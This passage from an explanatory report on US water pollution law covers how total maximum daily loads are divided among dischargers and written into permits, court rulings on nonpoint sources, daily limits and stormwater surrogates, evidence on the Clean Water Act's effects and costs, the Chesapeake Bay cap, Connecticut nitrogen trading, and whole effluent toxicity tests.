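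Most rivers have more than one point source, and the equation does not show how to divide the load among them. EPA's *Allocations* cites 19 methods in an agency manual and accepts any reasonable method that meets the water quality standards. It suggests considering cost, fairness, whether small dischargers can afford to pay, and whether some dischargers have already reduced their pollution.

Suppose plant A discharges 60 pounds a day and plant B discharges 40, and the state has 50 pounds to divide between them. Here are four ways it could divide them.

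| Method | Plant A, pounds a day | Plant B, pounds a day |
|---|---|---|
| Both cut by the same percentage | 30 | 20 |
| Both get the same load | 25 | 25 |
| Lowest total cost, if plant A can remove 50 pounds more cheaply | 10 | 40 |
| Same percentage cut, with credit because plant B has already come down from 80 pounds | 21 | 29 |

If a pound from either plant does the same damage, the river receives the same 50 pounds in each case, but Plant A would have to remove 50 pounds under the third method and only 30 under the first. If a pound from one plant does more damage than a pound from the other, because of where or when it enters the river, the state has to calculate the total and each plant's share together.

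A discharger's share can be tiny. The list for Toussaint Creek in Ohio, reproduced in EPA's slides, divides about 3.6 kilograms of phosphorus a day among ten dischargers. The village of Genoa's sewage plant gets 2.57 kilograms, a motel gets 22 grams and an elementary school gets 19 grams.

### From an allocation to a permit

A wasteload allocation binds a plant only through the plant's permit. A federal rule, 40 CFR 122.44(d)(1)(vii)(B), requires a permit's water-quality-based limits to be "consistent with the assumptions and requirements" of any EPA-approved wasteload allocation.

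In the worked example, the permit writer would compare the 40.7 pounds a day with the technology-based limit and apply the stricter of the two. If available treatment could get the waste down to 3 mg/L, the technology-based limit would be about 50 pounds a day, so the plant would have to meet the 40.7. At 2 mg/L, the technology-based limit would be about 33 pounds a day and would apply instead.

The permit doesn't have to repeat the allocation exactly. According to EPA's slides, "consistent" leaves some flexibility, so a permit writer could set a daily maximum together with a lower monthly average. EPA approves the load but not the resulting permit limits or the timetable for meeting them. Once a limit is in the permit, regulators and citizens can enforce it like any other.

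A limit of this kind is hard to loosen later. While the river still does not meet its standard, the state may revise the limit only if all the revised limits together will ensure that the river meets the standard, or if the state formally stops protecting the use in question, such as swimming.

### Why the farms' share is different

No federal permit exists for the farms' 12 pounds. In their Supreme Court brief in *Pronsolino v. Nastri*, government lawyers Olson, Sansonetti and colleagues stated that EPA cannot enforce these reductions against nonpoint sources or require a state to do so. EPA can only offer grants, though a state may choose to regulate farms under its own law.

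This gives a state a reason to be optimistic about farms. If the state expects the farms in the worked example to cut their load from the current 24 pounds a day to 12, it can allow the plant 40.7 pounds instead of 28.7. But if the farms don't improve, the river will receive 75.5 pounds on a low-flow day, and the concentration will be about 1.07 mg/L, above the standard even though the plant has complied. The margin of safety absorbs only part of the error. EPA's 1991 guidance therefore lets a state use expected nonpoint reductions to give point sources larger allocations only if there are specific assurances that the reductions will happen.

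In 1999 EPA proposed to require a plan for carrying out each load. States complained about the cost, farm groups disputed EPA's authority to include nonpoint pollution, and environmental groups thought the timetable was too slow. Congress held 13 hearings and then barred EPA from spending money on the rule in 2000 and 2001. The head of EPA signed the rule in July 2000, just before President Clinton signed the ban.

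EPA conceded in the published rule that the programme had produced "insufficient improvement in water quality". The rule never took effect, and the Bush administration withdrew it in March 2003. Many states write plans, but section 303(d) still doesn't explicitly require them.

### A river without pipes

The Garcia River in northern California has no point sources. Logging, roads and farming had filled it with sediment, which harmed fish migration and spawning. California left the Garcia and 16 other waters that missed their standards off its 1992 list. EPA added all 17, but California set no loads for them. Environmental and fishermen's groups sued EPA in 1995, and in a March 1997 consent decree EPA agreed to make sure the loads were set. When California missed the deadline for the Garcia a year later, EPA published its own load of 552 tons of sediment per square mile per year, 60% below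 the historical level.

Betty and Guido Pronsolino owned about 800 acres of forest near the river. When they applied for a logging permit in 1998, California required them to prevent 90% of the controllable sediment runoff from their roads. It also banned them from cutting certain large trees and from logging in the wet season. Their forester estimated that the restriction on large trees alone would cost $750,000. Another landowner's forester put the cost of the new rules at more than $10 million. The Pronsolinos and several farm groups sued EPA.

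The landowners argued that section 303(d) covers only waters where technology-based limits apply but are "not stringent enough", and that the Garcia River did not belong on the list because no such limits applied to it. Judge Berzon rejected this reading in *Pronsolino v. Nastri* (2002). She compared the limits to a teacher's rules on spelling, which may not be stringent enough to produce good writing if the students' grammar is poor. Under the landowners' reading, a single insignificant pipe would also have put the whole river on the list, and removing the pipe would have taken the river off again.

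The landowners also said that EPA was regulating land use, traditionally a matter for the states. The court disagreed because EPA had only calculated how much sediment the river could take, and California had decided whether and how to act on the figure. It called TMDLs "primarily informational tools". The landowners did face real costs, but state law imposed them. California continued to use its own law afterwards, and the North Coast Regional Water Board's *Total Maximum Daily Load Progress Report* lists state discharge requirements and a ban on certain discharges as the ways to carry out the Garcia River load limit.

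### "Daily means daily"

EPA had expressed the Garcia River's load per year. It took a similar approach to the Anacostia, a badly polluted river that flows through Washington, D.C., approving an annual limit for pollutants that use up oxygen and a seasonal limit for those that make the water murky. The environmental group Friends of the Earth objected that the law calls for a total maximum *daily* load.

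EPA replied that some pollutants do their damage slowly, so a large discharge on one day may do little harm as long as the total over the season or year stays low. In part of Washington, rain and sewage run through the same pipes, which overflow into the river during heavy storms. The city's water and sewer authority feared that to meet daily limits it would have to build a second set of pipes, at enormous cost.

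Judge David Tatel's opinion in *Friends of the Earth v. EPA* (2006) sided with the environmental group, saying, "Daily means daily, nothing else." He accepted that EPA might have good policy reasons for its position, but told it to take them to Congress. EPA could also change its 1978 decision that every pollutant was suitable for a daily load. An appeals court in New York had decided the opposite in 2001, finding that reading "daily" literally would be absurd for some pollutants. The Supreme Court left the disagreement unresolved in January 2007 by refusing to hear the Anacostia case (Friends of the Earth, 2008).

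The choice between a daily and an annual limit matters more for some pollutants than for others. At 40.7 pounds a day, the plant in the worked example could discharge about 14,900 pounds a year. If its only limit were that annual total, it could legally release 400 pounds on one dry day and discharge less later. On that day the river would contain about 6 mg/L, six times the standard. An annual limit is therefore nearly useless for a pollutant that poisons fish within hours, though a single day like this may make little difference if the pollutant feeds algae over a whole summer.

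EPA has since interpreted "daily" flexibly, telling states in its slides that the word "does not mean only 1 number". A load can have both a daily average and a higher daily maximum, or it can vary with the river's flow.

### One number or many

The largest load cap covers the Chesapeake Bay, whose watershed spans 64,000 square miles in six states and the District of Columbia. EPA published the cap in 2010, with the states' agreement, to limit nitrogen, phosphorus and sediment. It divided the total for each pollutant among point and nonpoint sources, set target dates for reductions and asked the states for assurances that they would meet them.

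The American Farm Bureau Federation and other trade associations sued EPA. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Upholds Chesapeake Bay TMDL, Defers to EPA Authority*, they argued that the word "total" allowed EPA to publish only one overall figure for each pollutant, and that anything more intruded on the states' power over land. Twenty-one states supported them in court, but only one of those states, West Virginia, drains into the Bay. Virginia, Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia supported EPA.

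In the worked example, the Farm Bureau's reading would have let EPA announce the total of 70.6 pounds but not the 40.7 or the 12. Nobody can derive the plant's limit from the total alone, so someone would still have had to divide it. The question was whether EPA could divide it and make the farms' share public.

The Third Circuit sided with EPA in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), upholding the allocations, the target dates and the request for assurances. EPA could therefore tell the states how much less pollution should come from their farms, but regulating the farms was still up to the states. The judges found the statute unclear and EPA's interpretation reasonable, which was enough under the rules on deference to agencies at the time. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Farm Bureau's appeal in February 2016, according to the U.S.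 Chamber of Commerce's *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA*. It abandoned the deference rules in 2024 but said it was not reopening earlier decisions that had relied on them.

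## What permits and load caps achieved, 1972 to 2026

The United States missed the Act's goals of making water clean enough for fishing and swimming by 1983 and ending pollutant discharges by 1985. *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (Keiser and Shapiro, 2017) reports that more than half of American river and stream miles still violate water quality standards. The water might have been dirtier without the Act, but for decades nobody had assembled the measurements needed to find out.

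### Fifty million readings

The economists Keiser and Shapiro gathered about 50 million pollution readings from 240,000 monitoring sites, covering 1962 to 2001. Nobody had planned these sites as a single national sample, and some states had far more than others. Keiser and Shapiro therefore adjusted for the season and time of day and compared each site only with itself in other years, so that a new site on a dirty river would not look like a rise in pollution.

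Water counted as fishable if it met limits for dissolved oxygen, oxygen-consuming waste, faecal bacteria and suspended solids. The table shows how fast three measures of pollution changed, in percentage points. The oxygen deficit is the gap between the oxygen in the water and the most it would be expected to hold at that temperature.

| Measure | Change per year before 1972 | Change per year from 1972 | Total change, 1972 to 2001 |
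|---|---|---|---|
| Share of waters not fishable | −1.5 | −0.4 | −11.8 |
| Share of waters not swimmable | −1.8 | −0.4 | −11.4 |
| Oxygen deficit | −1.0 | −0.2 | −5.6 |

Pollution fell substantially after 1972, though more slowly than before, and almost stopped falling after 1990. Economists who studied the figures reject the conclusion that the Act slowed the clean-up, because few sites recorded data before the 1970s and new treatment plants took years to build. The easiest improvements may also have come first. Many states had pollution laws before the Act, and the share of industrial waste water that received treatment had grown substantially during the 1960s.

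A national trend cannot show which law or event caused it. Lead in the water fell by about 10% a year, for example, but the ban on leaded petrol may explain much of the decline. Rivers also became less acidic at about the same rate as rain, probably because of controls on air pollution.

### What the sewage-plant grants bought

Besides requiring permits, the Act helped pay for sewage treatment. The federal government gave towns about 35,000 grants, some under earlier laws, to build and improve sewage plants and sewers. The projects cost about $650 billion over their lifetimes, in 2014 dollars, including what towns paid to build and run them.

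Keiser and Shapiro estimated the effect of a grant by comparing changes in water quality downstream and upstream of the sewage plant. Because rivers flow one way, a better plant cleans only the water below it. If the oxygen deficit fell by three percentage points downstream after a grant and by two points upstream, they would attribute the one-point difference to the grant, after further adjusting for changes that affected the whole river basin.

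On average, each grant reduced both the oxygen deficit downstream and the chance that the water there was unfit for fishing by about 0.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated within 25 miles of the plant and lasted about 30 years. Before the grants, upstream and downstream waters had followed similar trends, which makes it more likely that the grants caused the difference. Making one mile of river fishable cost around $1.5 million a year.

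Economists can study the effect of grants by comparing a town that got one in 1975 with a town that got one in 1985. The same method would not work for permits, because the government issued them to most plants and industries across the country in the early 1970s, which left no comparable group of plants without them.

The two policies also overlapped at sewage plants. The Act required every municipal plant to install *secondary treatment*, in which bacteria break down the waste, by 1977. Nearly a third of plants still lacked it in 1978, but almost none did by 1996. The requirement gave towns a reason to build, and grants paid for much of the work. The estimate for grants therefore can't show what the requirement would have achieved without that money.

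### Was it worth the cost?

The average grant project cost about $31 million. Keiser and Shapiro used census data from 1970 to 2000 to compare home values near plants that received grants earlier with those near plants that received them later. They estimated that a grant raised the total value of homes within 25 miles of the affected river by about $7 million, roughly a quarter of the cost.

House prices can leave out much of the benefit of cleaner water. Buyers who don't know that the river is cleaner won't pay extra for it. A grant may also raise sewer fees, which would lower house prices even if the river has improved. House prices near the river don't include what cleaner water is worth to people who live far away. If the measured benefit is 25 cents per dollar spent, the missing benefits would have to be worth at least 75 cents for the grants to break even.

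Other water quality policies also have low estimated benefits relative to their costs. *The Low but Uncertain Measured Benefits of US Water Quality Policy* (Keiser, Kling and Shapiro, 2018) reviewed 20 cost-benefit analyses and found a median ratio of benefits to costs of 0.37. All major federal regulations from 2002 to 2012 had combined estimated benefits of 3.5 to 12.3 times their costs, but the six that concerned surface water had estimated benefits of only 5% or 6% of their costs.

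Part of the difference may come from what analysts count. Better health can make up more than 95% of the measured benefits of air pollution rules, but it contributes little or nothing in most studies of surface water, because analysts assume that drinking water plants remove anything harmful. Many studies count factories' costs of removing toxic chemicals but not the benefits, and several leave out coasts.

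The largest disagreement concerns *existence value*, the value people place on a clean river or a living species even if they never see it. Economists can measure it only by asking people what they would pay. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, a survey that included existence value produced an estimate more than a thousand times as large as one based on people's actual behaviour. Water policy can therefore pass or fail a cost-benefit test depending on whether an economist trusts such surveys.

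Keiser and colleagues write that the costs are also uncertain, because estimates usually leave out the effect on consumers when regulation raises prices in industries with little competition. The policies also cost more than necessary, because similar technology limits apply to plants with very different costs and most farms have no binding limits. They conclude that the existing evidence is not enough to determine whether the benefits exceed the costs.

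### Violations and fines

For decades, more than 20% of facilities with individual Clean Water Act permits were in *significant noncompliance*, EPA's term for serious violations, according to Stormwater's *EPA & State Partners Announce 50% Reduction in Noncompliance of the Clean Water Act*. EPA and 47 states then set out to halve the rate. It fell from 20.3% at the start of 2018 to 9.0% about five years later, which would be roughly 4,100 of the 46,000 permitted facilities.

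It is hard to say how much cleaner the discharges became. Before a 2015 rule required facilities to report electronically, EPA could not calculate a reliable rate for all 46,000 of them, according to WaterWorld's *EPA announces major improvement in CWA compliance*. Filling gaps in the data was a central part of EPA's campaign, so some of the fall may reflect better records. In 2021 GAO warned that the data were still incomplete and contained errors, and recommended that EPA assess their quality before using them to measure its progress.

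Large sources of air pollution have instruments that record emissions every hour, but Keiser and colleagues note that water dischargers usually report only quarterly and that missing reports are a systematic problem. A national violation rate therefore depends partly on which dischargers report.

Some violations persist for years. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, found 3,001 facilities with long-running significant noncompliance in EPA's database in January 2026. This count can't be compared directly with the 9% rate, because it leaves out facilities whose violations began more recently.

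Fines appear to greatly reduce violations, even at plants that weren't fined. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, estimated that one additional fine for a water pollution violation reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year (for example, from 3% of plants to about 1%). The effect was almost as strong on other plants as on the one fined. They attribute this to the regulator's reputation, since a fine shows every plant manager in the state that the regulator is willing to punish.

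A study that followed only the fined plant would miss most of this effect. But regulators don't issue fines at random, and a state that starts fining polluters may also be getting stricter in other ways, whose effects are hard to separate from those of the fine. Any evidence from plants' own reports also covers only the violations they disclose. Even so, the result suggests that a regulator with a small budget can influence many permit holders by punishing a few, provided that each holder is subject to a limit.

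### How far load caps met their targets

In 2013 GAO reviewed the TMDL programme. It surveyed state officials and asked water experts to examine 25 long-established TMDLs chosen at random, according to *GAO Report Cites Need for TMDL Revisions to Improve Water Quality* (2014) by ASDWA, an association of state drinking water officials.

The officials reported that 83% of the load caps had achieved their targets for point sources, but only 20% had done so for nonpoint sources. At least two-thirds of the long-established load caps lacked willing landowners and adequate funding, which the officials considered among the most helpful conditions for carrying out a cap. The Water Environment Federation's *GAO Report Recommends Clean Water Act Regulate Farm Discharges* (2014) also cites an estimate that cleaning up waters damaged by nonpoint pollution would take more than 1,000 years, which mainly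 shows how slow progress was when GAO wrote.

The percentages depend on the judgment of officials who were partly assessing their own work and who may know much more about a sewage plant, which has a permit and a meter, than about the farms upstream. But a bias of a few percentage points would not explain a gap of 63 points. The experts examined only 25 load caps, so a proportion near one half would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The survey also can't show what the rivers would have been like without a load cap.

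Tomczyk, Naslund and colleagues (2023), in *Nonpoint source pollution measures in the Clean Water Act have no detectable impact*, tested whether the Act's measures against nonpoint pollution had changed ten-year trends in nitrogen and phosphorus in inland waters, and found no detectable effect. Small local improvements might not show up in such trends, and fertilizer already in the soil can keep washing out for years after a farmer changes methods.

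*Cleaner Waters and Urbanization* (Ren and West 2023) found more encouraging results for public works projects that the Act funds in rural watersheds. It compared funded watersheds, before and after a project, with unfunded ones. The projects reduced pollution significantly, and their economic benefits were at least four times what the government spent. More than half of the benefit came from new housing, so the national gain is smaller if developers would otherwise have built some of those homes elsewhere.

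Both results can be true, because a project may clean up its own stream while the country has too few projects to change the overall trend. According to a bleaker account in the law review article *Dirty Water* (2025), controlling point sources improved water quality rapidly after 1972, but progress has since stalled and in many places begun to reverse. The national readings support the claim of a slowdown, but they also show that the improvement began before the Act.

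### The Chesapeake Bay

The largest test of a load cap is in the Chesapeake Bay, where nitrogen and phosphorus leave parts of the water short of oxygen. The states had made voluntary agreements in 1987 and 2000. EPA set the cap in 2010 at the states' request and to meet its commitments under consent decrees from the late 1990s in Virginia and the District of Columbia, according to the Chesapeake Bay Program (2025), the partnership that runs the clean-up.

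EPA limited the six states and the District to a combined 185.9 million pounds of nitrogen, 12.5 million pounds of phosphorus and 6.45 billion pounds of sediment a year, cuts of about 25%, 24% and 20%. Pennsylvania, which has no shoreline on the Bay, received the largest share of the nitrogen, about 74 million pounds, followed by Virginia with 53 million and Maryland with 39 million. Each state then wrote a plan that divided its share among sewage plants, farms, urban runoff and other sources. The measures in these plans were all supposed to be in place by 2025.

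Regulators put the sewage plants' allocations into their permits, and in 2016 EPA announced that the wastewater sector had already met its 2025 limits for nitrogen and phosphorus. Most of the remaining reductions had to come from land, especially farms, where the states relied heavily on subsidies and voluntary measures.

The partnership as a whole met its sediment goal but missed its nitrogen and phosphorus goals, according to the Maryland Governor's Office's *Governor Moore Announces Maryland Achieves Nearly All 2025 Chesapeake Bay Restoration Goals*. E&E News' *Trump admin, states recommit to Chesapeake Bay cleanup* reports that the states missed all three, although the Bay's health had generally improved over the previous decade.

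Officials judge progress toward the targets largely with a computer model. States report actions such as planting trees along a stream or upgrading a sewage plant, and the model estimates how much they will reduce pollution. Virginia's *2025 Chesapeake Bay and Virginia Waters Clean-Up Plan* credits the state with 100% of its planned reduction in sediment, 91% in phosphorus and 84% in nitrogen. The state also expects its estimated phosphorus load to fall further once the model accounts for a 2011 law on lawn fertilizer, though that correction would not change the amount of phosphorus in the water.

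In December 2025 the Chesapeake Bay partners approved a revised agreement. They will keep working toward the old targets while they calculate new ones by the end of 2030, then write new or amended plans to meet those by 2040 (Inside Climate News, *After Missing 2025 Goals, Chesapeake Bay Leaders Agree on Longer Timeline*). They will assess their progress in 2033. The 2010 targets remain legally binding on the states, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Bay Pact Revisions Set for Dec 2 Approval* (2025), though not on individual farmers.

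There is no uncapped Chesapeake Bay for comparison, so nobody can measure exactly how much the cap contributed. The missed deadline does show that publishing a pollution load target for farms, with target dates and state plans, did not produce the reductions on time. Sewage plants faced the same deadline, but each had a limit in its permit.

### Trading nitrogen in Connecticut

Long Island Sound, between Connecticut and New York, had a similar shortage of oxygen. In 2000 the two states set a load cap that required point sources to cut their nitrogen by 58.5% from a baseline of 59,000 pounds a day. The sources met that goal in 2016, according to the Long Island Sound Partnership's *Nitrogen Loading*. By 2025 their combined load had fallen to 18,909 pounds a day, 68% below the baseline.

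Since 2002, Connecticut has let its municipal sewage plants trade nitrogen credits. A plant earns credits by removing more nitrogen than required, and a plant that removes too little can buy them. State law (reproduced on FindLaw) puts the environment commissioner in charge of the exchange, with help from an advisory board. The programme sets the price of a credit each year, according to *Municipalities View of the Connecticut Nitrogen Credit Trading Program*.

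Suppose two plants must each remove another 100 pounds a day. Plant A can do it for $5 a pound and plant B for $20, so together they would pay $2,500 a day. If plant A removes all 200 pounds and sells the extra credits to plant B, the total cost falls to $1,000 a day.

Because location matters here too, the load figures count "trade-equalized" pounds, which give less weight to nitrogen released far up a river. If only half of plant A's nitrogen reached the damaged water, plant A would have to remove its own 100 pounds plus another 200 to make up for plant B's 100. The total cost would be $1,500, still less than without trading.

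The totals for the Sound combine Connecticut's plants with New York's, so they cannot show how much trading helped. The cap required the reduction, and trading gave Connecticut a potentially cheaper way to achieve it. All the traders were sewage plants with permits and measured discharges. NEIWPCC (2021), an interstate water pollution commission, called the exchange successful but concluded that expanding trading in the region was unlikely to be an effective way to meet the goals for the Sound.

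### Why pipes improved more reliably than land

A sewage plant's operator can measure the nitrogen at the outfall and install equipment to remove it, and the regulator knows whom to fine if the plant exceeds its limit. The nitrogen that runs off a farm depends on the soil, the weather, and when and how the farmer spreads fertilizer. Congress originally left farm runoff out partly because it was harder to monitor and partly because few people saw it as an important problem, according to *US Water Pollution Regulation over the Past Half Century* (Keiser and Shapiro, 2019). Reducing runoff can also mean telling farmers how to use their land, which the American system generally leaves to the states.

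The law and funding also matter. Large animal feedlots need permits, but fields do not. Sewage plants received hundreds of billions of dollars of investment along with their permits, while the federal programmes for farm pollution are poorly funded. Sewage plants might have improved much more slowly with permits alone, and Ren and West's results suggest that rural land can improve too when the government pays for the work.

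## Limits on harm that no single measurement captures, 1984 to 2025

Permits work best for a single measurable substance like nitrogen. But wastewater can harm fish even when every substance in it is within its limit, and a creek can lose its wildlife mainly because too much rainwater rushes through it. Starting in the 1980s, regulators tried testing whole discharges on live animals, capping an easily measured stand-in for the pollutant, and holding dischargers responsible for the condition of the water they discharged into. Courts upheld the animal tests but struck down a prominent example of each of the other two.

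### Water fleas as instruments

A state can write a water quality criterion as a number, such as no more than 0.05 milligrams of chromium per litre, or as a general statement, such as "no toxics in toxic amounts". Permits have to meet both. A permit writer can work back from the chromium figure to a limit for each pipe, but the general statement doesn't specify a substance or an amount. Judge Patricia Wald wrote in *American Paper Institute, Inc. v. U.S. E.P.A.* (1993) that some permit writers "threw up their hands" and ignored such statements.

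Several pollutants can do harm together at concentrations that would be harmless alone, so a separate limit for every chemical would not prevent all harm. In 1984 EPA advised permit writers to combine chemical limits with biological tests, which became known as *whole effluent toxicity* tests. According to EPA's *Whole Effluent Toxicity Methods*, these tests measure how a facility's wastewater as a whole affects the survival, growth and reproduction of organisms.

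A laboratory mixes the wastewater with clean water in several proportions. It puts a batch of animals, often water fleas or small fish called fathead minnows, into each mixture and another batch into clean water alone. *Acute* tests count deaths, while *chronic* tests measure growth or reproduction. A chronic test on water fleas might give these results.

| Waste water in the mixture | Average young per water flea | Statistically significant harm? |
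|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | (comparison) |
| 6.25% | 25 | No |
| 12.5% | 24 | No |
| 25% | 22 | No |
| 50% | 15 | Yes |
| 100% | 4 | Yes |

The *no-effect concentration* is the highest share of waste water at which the laboratory finds no significant harm. Here it is 25%, because the small drop from 24 young to 22 could be chance. To get a figure that rises with toxicity, EPA divides 100 by the no-effect concentration, so this sample has 100 ÷ 25 = 4 chronic *toxic units*. A sample with a no-effect concentration of 50% would have 2.

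Toxic units let a permit writer treat toxicity much like a chemical. In the earlier example of a total load, the sewage plant supplied 2 million of the 8.46 million gallons that flowed past each day in a drought, or about 24%. If the water upstream was harmless, waste water with 4 toxic units would give the river about 0.95 of a unit, just under the 1 unit that corresponds to the no-effect concentration. To keep the river at or below 1 unit, the state could set the plant's limit at about 4.2.

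The threshold in the table is approximate. The laboratory tested no concentrations between 25% and 50%, so the true value could lie anywhere in that range. A failed test also does not identify the substance responsible. To find it, the plant may have to remove one kind of substance, such as metals, from part of a sample and test that part on water fleas again.

### *Edison Electric Institute v. EPA*

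EPA adopted national methods for these tests in 1995. Dischargers sued, and EPA revised the methods under a settlement. In 2002 it reapproved most of them and withdrew two (EPA, *Guidelines Establishing Test Procedures for the Analysis of Pollutants*, 2002). Groups representing companies and towns, including the Edison Electric Institute for power companies, then challenged four of the chronic tests.

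In *Edison Electric Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the challenge in an opinion by Judge Raymond Randolph. The groups complained that EPA had not shown the tests to be accurate in the usual scientific sense. A laboratory can check an instrument that measures mercury by adding a known amount to pure water and seeing whether the instrument gives the right figure. It cannot check a toxicity test this way, because the test itself defines toxicity. The court accepted that EPA could instead check whether repeated tests of the same sample gave similar results.

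EPA and the groups drew opposite conclusions from largely the same data. EPA calculated a *coefficient of variation*, which compares the spread of repeated results with their average, of about 0.43, within the range of 0.03 to 0.64 for its approved chemical methods. The groups got 1.47 because they first converted the percentages to toxic units. This exaggerates differences between highly toxic samples, since halving the no-effect concentration from 100% to 50% adds 1 toxic unit, but halving it from 25% to 12.5% adds 4. The court called the groups' figure "grossly inflated".

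EPA and the groups also disagreed about false positives. EPA counted a false positive when a test found toxicity in a clean sample, which happened 1.3% of the time overall and no more than 5% for any single test. The groups counted every result above a sample's median toxicity and claimed rates of 12.5% to 56%. They worried about a plant with a limit of 3 toxic units whose wastewater usually tested at 2 but occasionally at 4. Randolph agreed that this was a real problem but said that it concerned precision, and that the same variation would let some violators pass. EPA had designed the tests to favour dischargers, allowing a false negative rate of up to 20%.

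Even EPA's low false positive rates add up over repeated tests. If errors are independent, a plant that tests harmless wastewater every month has about a 15% chance of at least one false positive a year at a rate of 1.3% per test, and a 46% chance at 5%. EPA warned regulators not to seek a civil penalty based on a single test, and the court left dischargers free to dispute individual results.

The groups' last major objection was that harm in a laboratory might not mean harm in a stream, especially in western states, where the water has different chemistry. EPA had studies from the 1990s, some of them in western waters, that supported a link between the two, and the court considered it unrealistic to demand a study of every stream. The court was judging whether EPA had acted reasonably, and it did not decide how well tests on water fleas in a given laboratory predict what happens to fish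 in a given river. It left states to adjust their limits to local conditions.

### Capping rainwater to control sediment

Accotink Creek runs for 25 miles through the suburbs of Fairfax County, Virginia, to the Potomac River. Sediment had harmed the animals that live on its bed. Virginia did not set a total load, so EPA set one in April 2011. The agency limited stormwater to 681.8 cubic feet per acre per day instead of limiting tons of sediment.

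That was 48% below the existing flow of 1,327.7 cubic feet, according to Seth Brown of the Water Environment Federation, who lived beside one of the creek's tributaries. EPA estimated how much sediment different flows would carry and used two healthier streams for comparison. Brown doubted the comparison because more than 70% of the soil around Accotink Creek drained poorly, and soil around the other two streams drained much better. Estimates of how much sediment a stream carries can also be wrong by a factor of ten.

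EPA had practical reasons for choosing stormwater. Fast runoff erodes stream banks and washes in dirt from elsewhere, and it can carry several pollutants that do more harm together than separately. Engineers and planners also know how to reduce runoff from a road or car park but seldom work with loads of individual pollutants, as Robisch (2014) argued in *The Future of Proxy Total Maximum Daily Loads*.

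The Virginia Department of Transportation and Fairfax County sued EPA, and in January 2013 federal judge Liam O'Grady ruled for them in *Virginia Department of Transportation v. EPA*. Section 303(d) calls for total loads for pollutants, and he understood both sides to agree that sediment was a pollutant and stormwater was not. He therefore held that EPA could not cap stormwater, even if stormwater tracked sediment closely. The environmental group NRDC, in *Court decision undermines runoff pollution controls, but numerous important protections remain*, denied that EPA had conceded that stormwater was not a pollutant, and EPA's brief did argue, as a fallback, that it could count as one.

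O'Grady compared the case to the Anacostia River ruling that "daily means daily", where EPA had also argued that a different kind of limit would work better. EPA cited *Weyerhaeuser v. Costle*, which had accepted limits on harmless properties of waste water as indicators of harm. O'Grady replied that those indicators were part of the polluting discharge itself.

The judge added that EPA's reading would be unreasonable even if the statute were unclear. EPA had approved about 3,700 total loads for sediment nationwide but had tried to control sediment through stormwater flow only four times, and opponents had challenged all four (Edwards 2013, *Court Holds for First Time That EPA Cannot Regulate Stormwater*). He reasoned that if sediment depended on runoff as EPA claimed, EPA could just as easily have written the limit in terms of sediment.

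In the Center for Progressive Reform's *An Important Stormwater Case*, the law professor Dave Owen considered EPA's case much stronger than Judge O'Grady did, because EPA used runoff only as a measure of sediment. But O'Grady's last point is hard to answer for a creek where sediment was the only pollutant at issue. It is weaker where a surrogate represents a mixture of pollutants that nobody can measure separately.

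This was a trial court's ruling, so it did not bind courts elsewhere, and EPA did not appeal. Hall (2013) pointed out in *Court Rules EPA Cannot Set TMDL For Stormwater* that the ruling did not affect permits for stormwater from cities and industry, because another part of the Act expressly authorises them. Robisch suggested that EPA could set a legally required load for sediment and publish a runoff target alongside it, or that states could use their broader powers to cap runoff.

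### The same creek in tons

Virginia eventually replaced EPA's cap with limits on sediment itself. The Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin's *Sediment TMDLs for the Accotink Creek Watershed, Fairfax County, Virginia* (2017) identified sediment, chloride, altered water flow and altered habitat as the four probable causes of the damage. Only sediment and chloride could receive total loads, because the other two were not pollutants.

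Virginia had no numeric standard for sediment. The commission used a computer model to estimate that upper Accotink Creek, including a tributary called Long Branch, received 14,856 tons of sediment a year, 18.3 times the 811 tons it would receive if forest covered the whole area. It then compared this ratio with the health of bottom-dwelling animals in Accotink's three damaged stretches and in six healthier streams. On average, the animals were healthy where the ratio was 5.07 or less.

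Multiplying 811 by 5.07 gives a total load of about 4,100 tons a year. The commission assigned 1,148 tons to Long Branch and 2,969 to the rest of the upper creek, where sediment would have to fall by 73%. The Department of Transportation, which had won the lawsuit, now shared a limit with Fairfax County and two other permit holders. Together they had to cut their sediment in the upper creek from 5,394 tons a year to 1,282.

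A limit on sediment satisfied the statute, but sediment was no easier to estimate. Most of it came from the stream's own banks, and the model's first figure for bank erosion in Long Branch was so low that the commission multiplied it by 7.45 to match estimates based on measurements. Whoever carries out the limit will still have to slow the water to protect the banks.

### Surrogates in permits

Permit writers have more freedom to use surrogates. A 1989 rule gives them three ways to turn a general standard such as "no toxics in toxic amounts" into a limit. They can calculate a number from state policy, use a number that EPA recommends, or limit an *indicator parameter*, a surrogate for the pollutant of concern. The appeals court in Washington upheld the rule in the 1993 *American Paper Institute* case, calling it an "eminently reasonable" way to carry out the general standards, according to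 the Environmental Law Reporter's *American Paper Inst. v. EPA*.

For example, some metals cling to particles, so a permit might limit suspended particles instead of each metal. The rule imposes four conditions:

- The permit must name the pollutants that the indicator is meant to control.
- The permit writer must find that meeting the indicator limit will control those pollutants well enough to meet the water quality standard, and must explain the basis for the limit.
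- The permit must require enough monitoring of the discharge and the river to show that this remains true.
- The permit must let the regulator change the limit if the indicator stops working.

Under air pollution law, courts have also let EPA regulate fine particles as a surrogate for toxic metals in smoke when the agency showed that the two were adequately correlated, as the law firm Bracewell noted in *Court Rejects EPA Attempt to Regulate Stormwater Itself*. O'Grady distinguished EPA's powers over permits from its powers under section 303(d), so his ruling gives dischargers little basis for challenging an indicator limit that meets the four conditions.

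### Sewage that travels through the ground

A permit writer can limit an indicator only if the law requires the discharger to have a permit. In *County of Maui v. Hawaii Wildlife Fund* (2020), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the law requires a permit when waste reaches the sea indirectly. A treatment plant on Maui pumped around 4 million gallons of treated sewage a day into deep wells, and much of it travelled about half a mile through groundwater to the Pacific.

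The wells were point sources, but they did not empty directly into the ocean. The county and the federal government argued that pollution reaching the sea through groundwater never needed a permit. A lower court had required one whenever more than a minimal amount of pollution could be traced back to a point source. The Supreme Court rejected both positions by six votes to three, because the county's rule would let a factory avoid the permit system by ending its pipe a few metres short of the shore, and the lower court's rule could require permits for pollution that took many years to reach the sea.

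The Court held that a discharger needs a permit for a direct discharge or its "functional equivalent". Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion listed seven factors that may matter, depending on the case:

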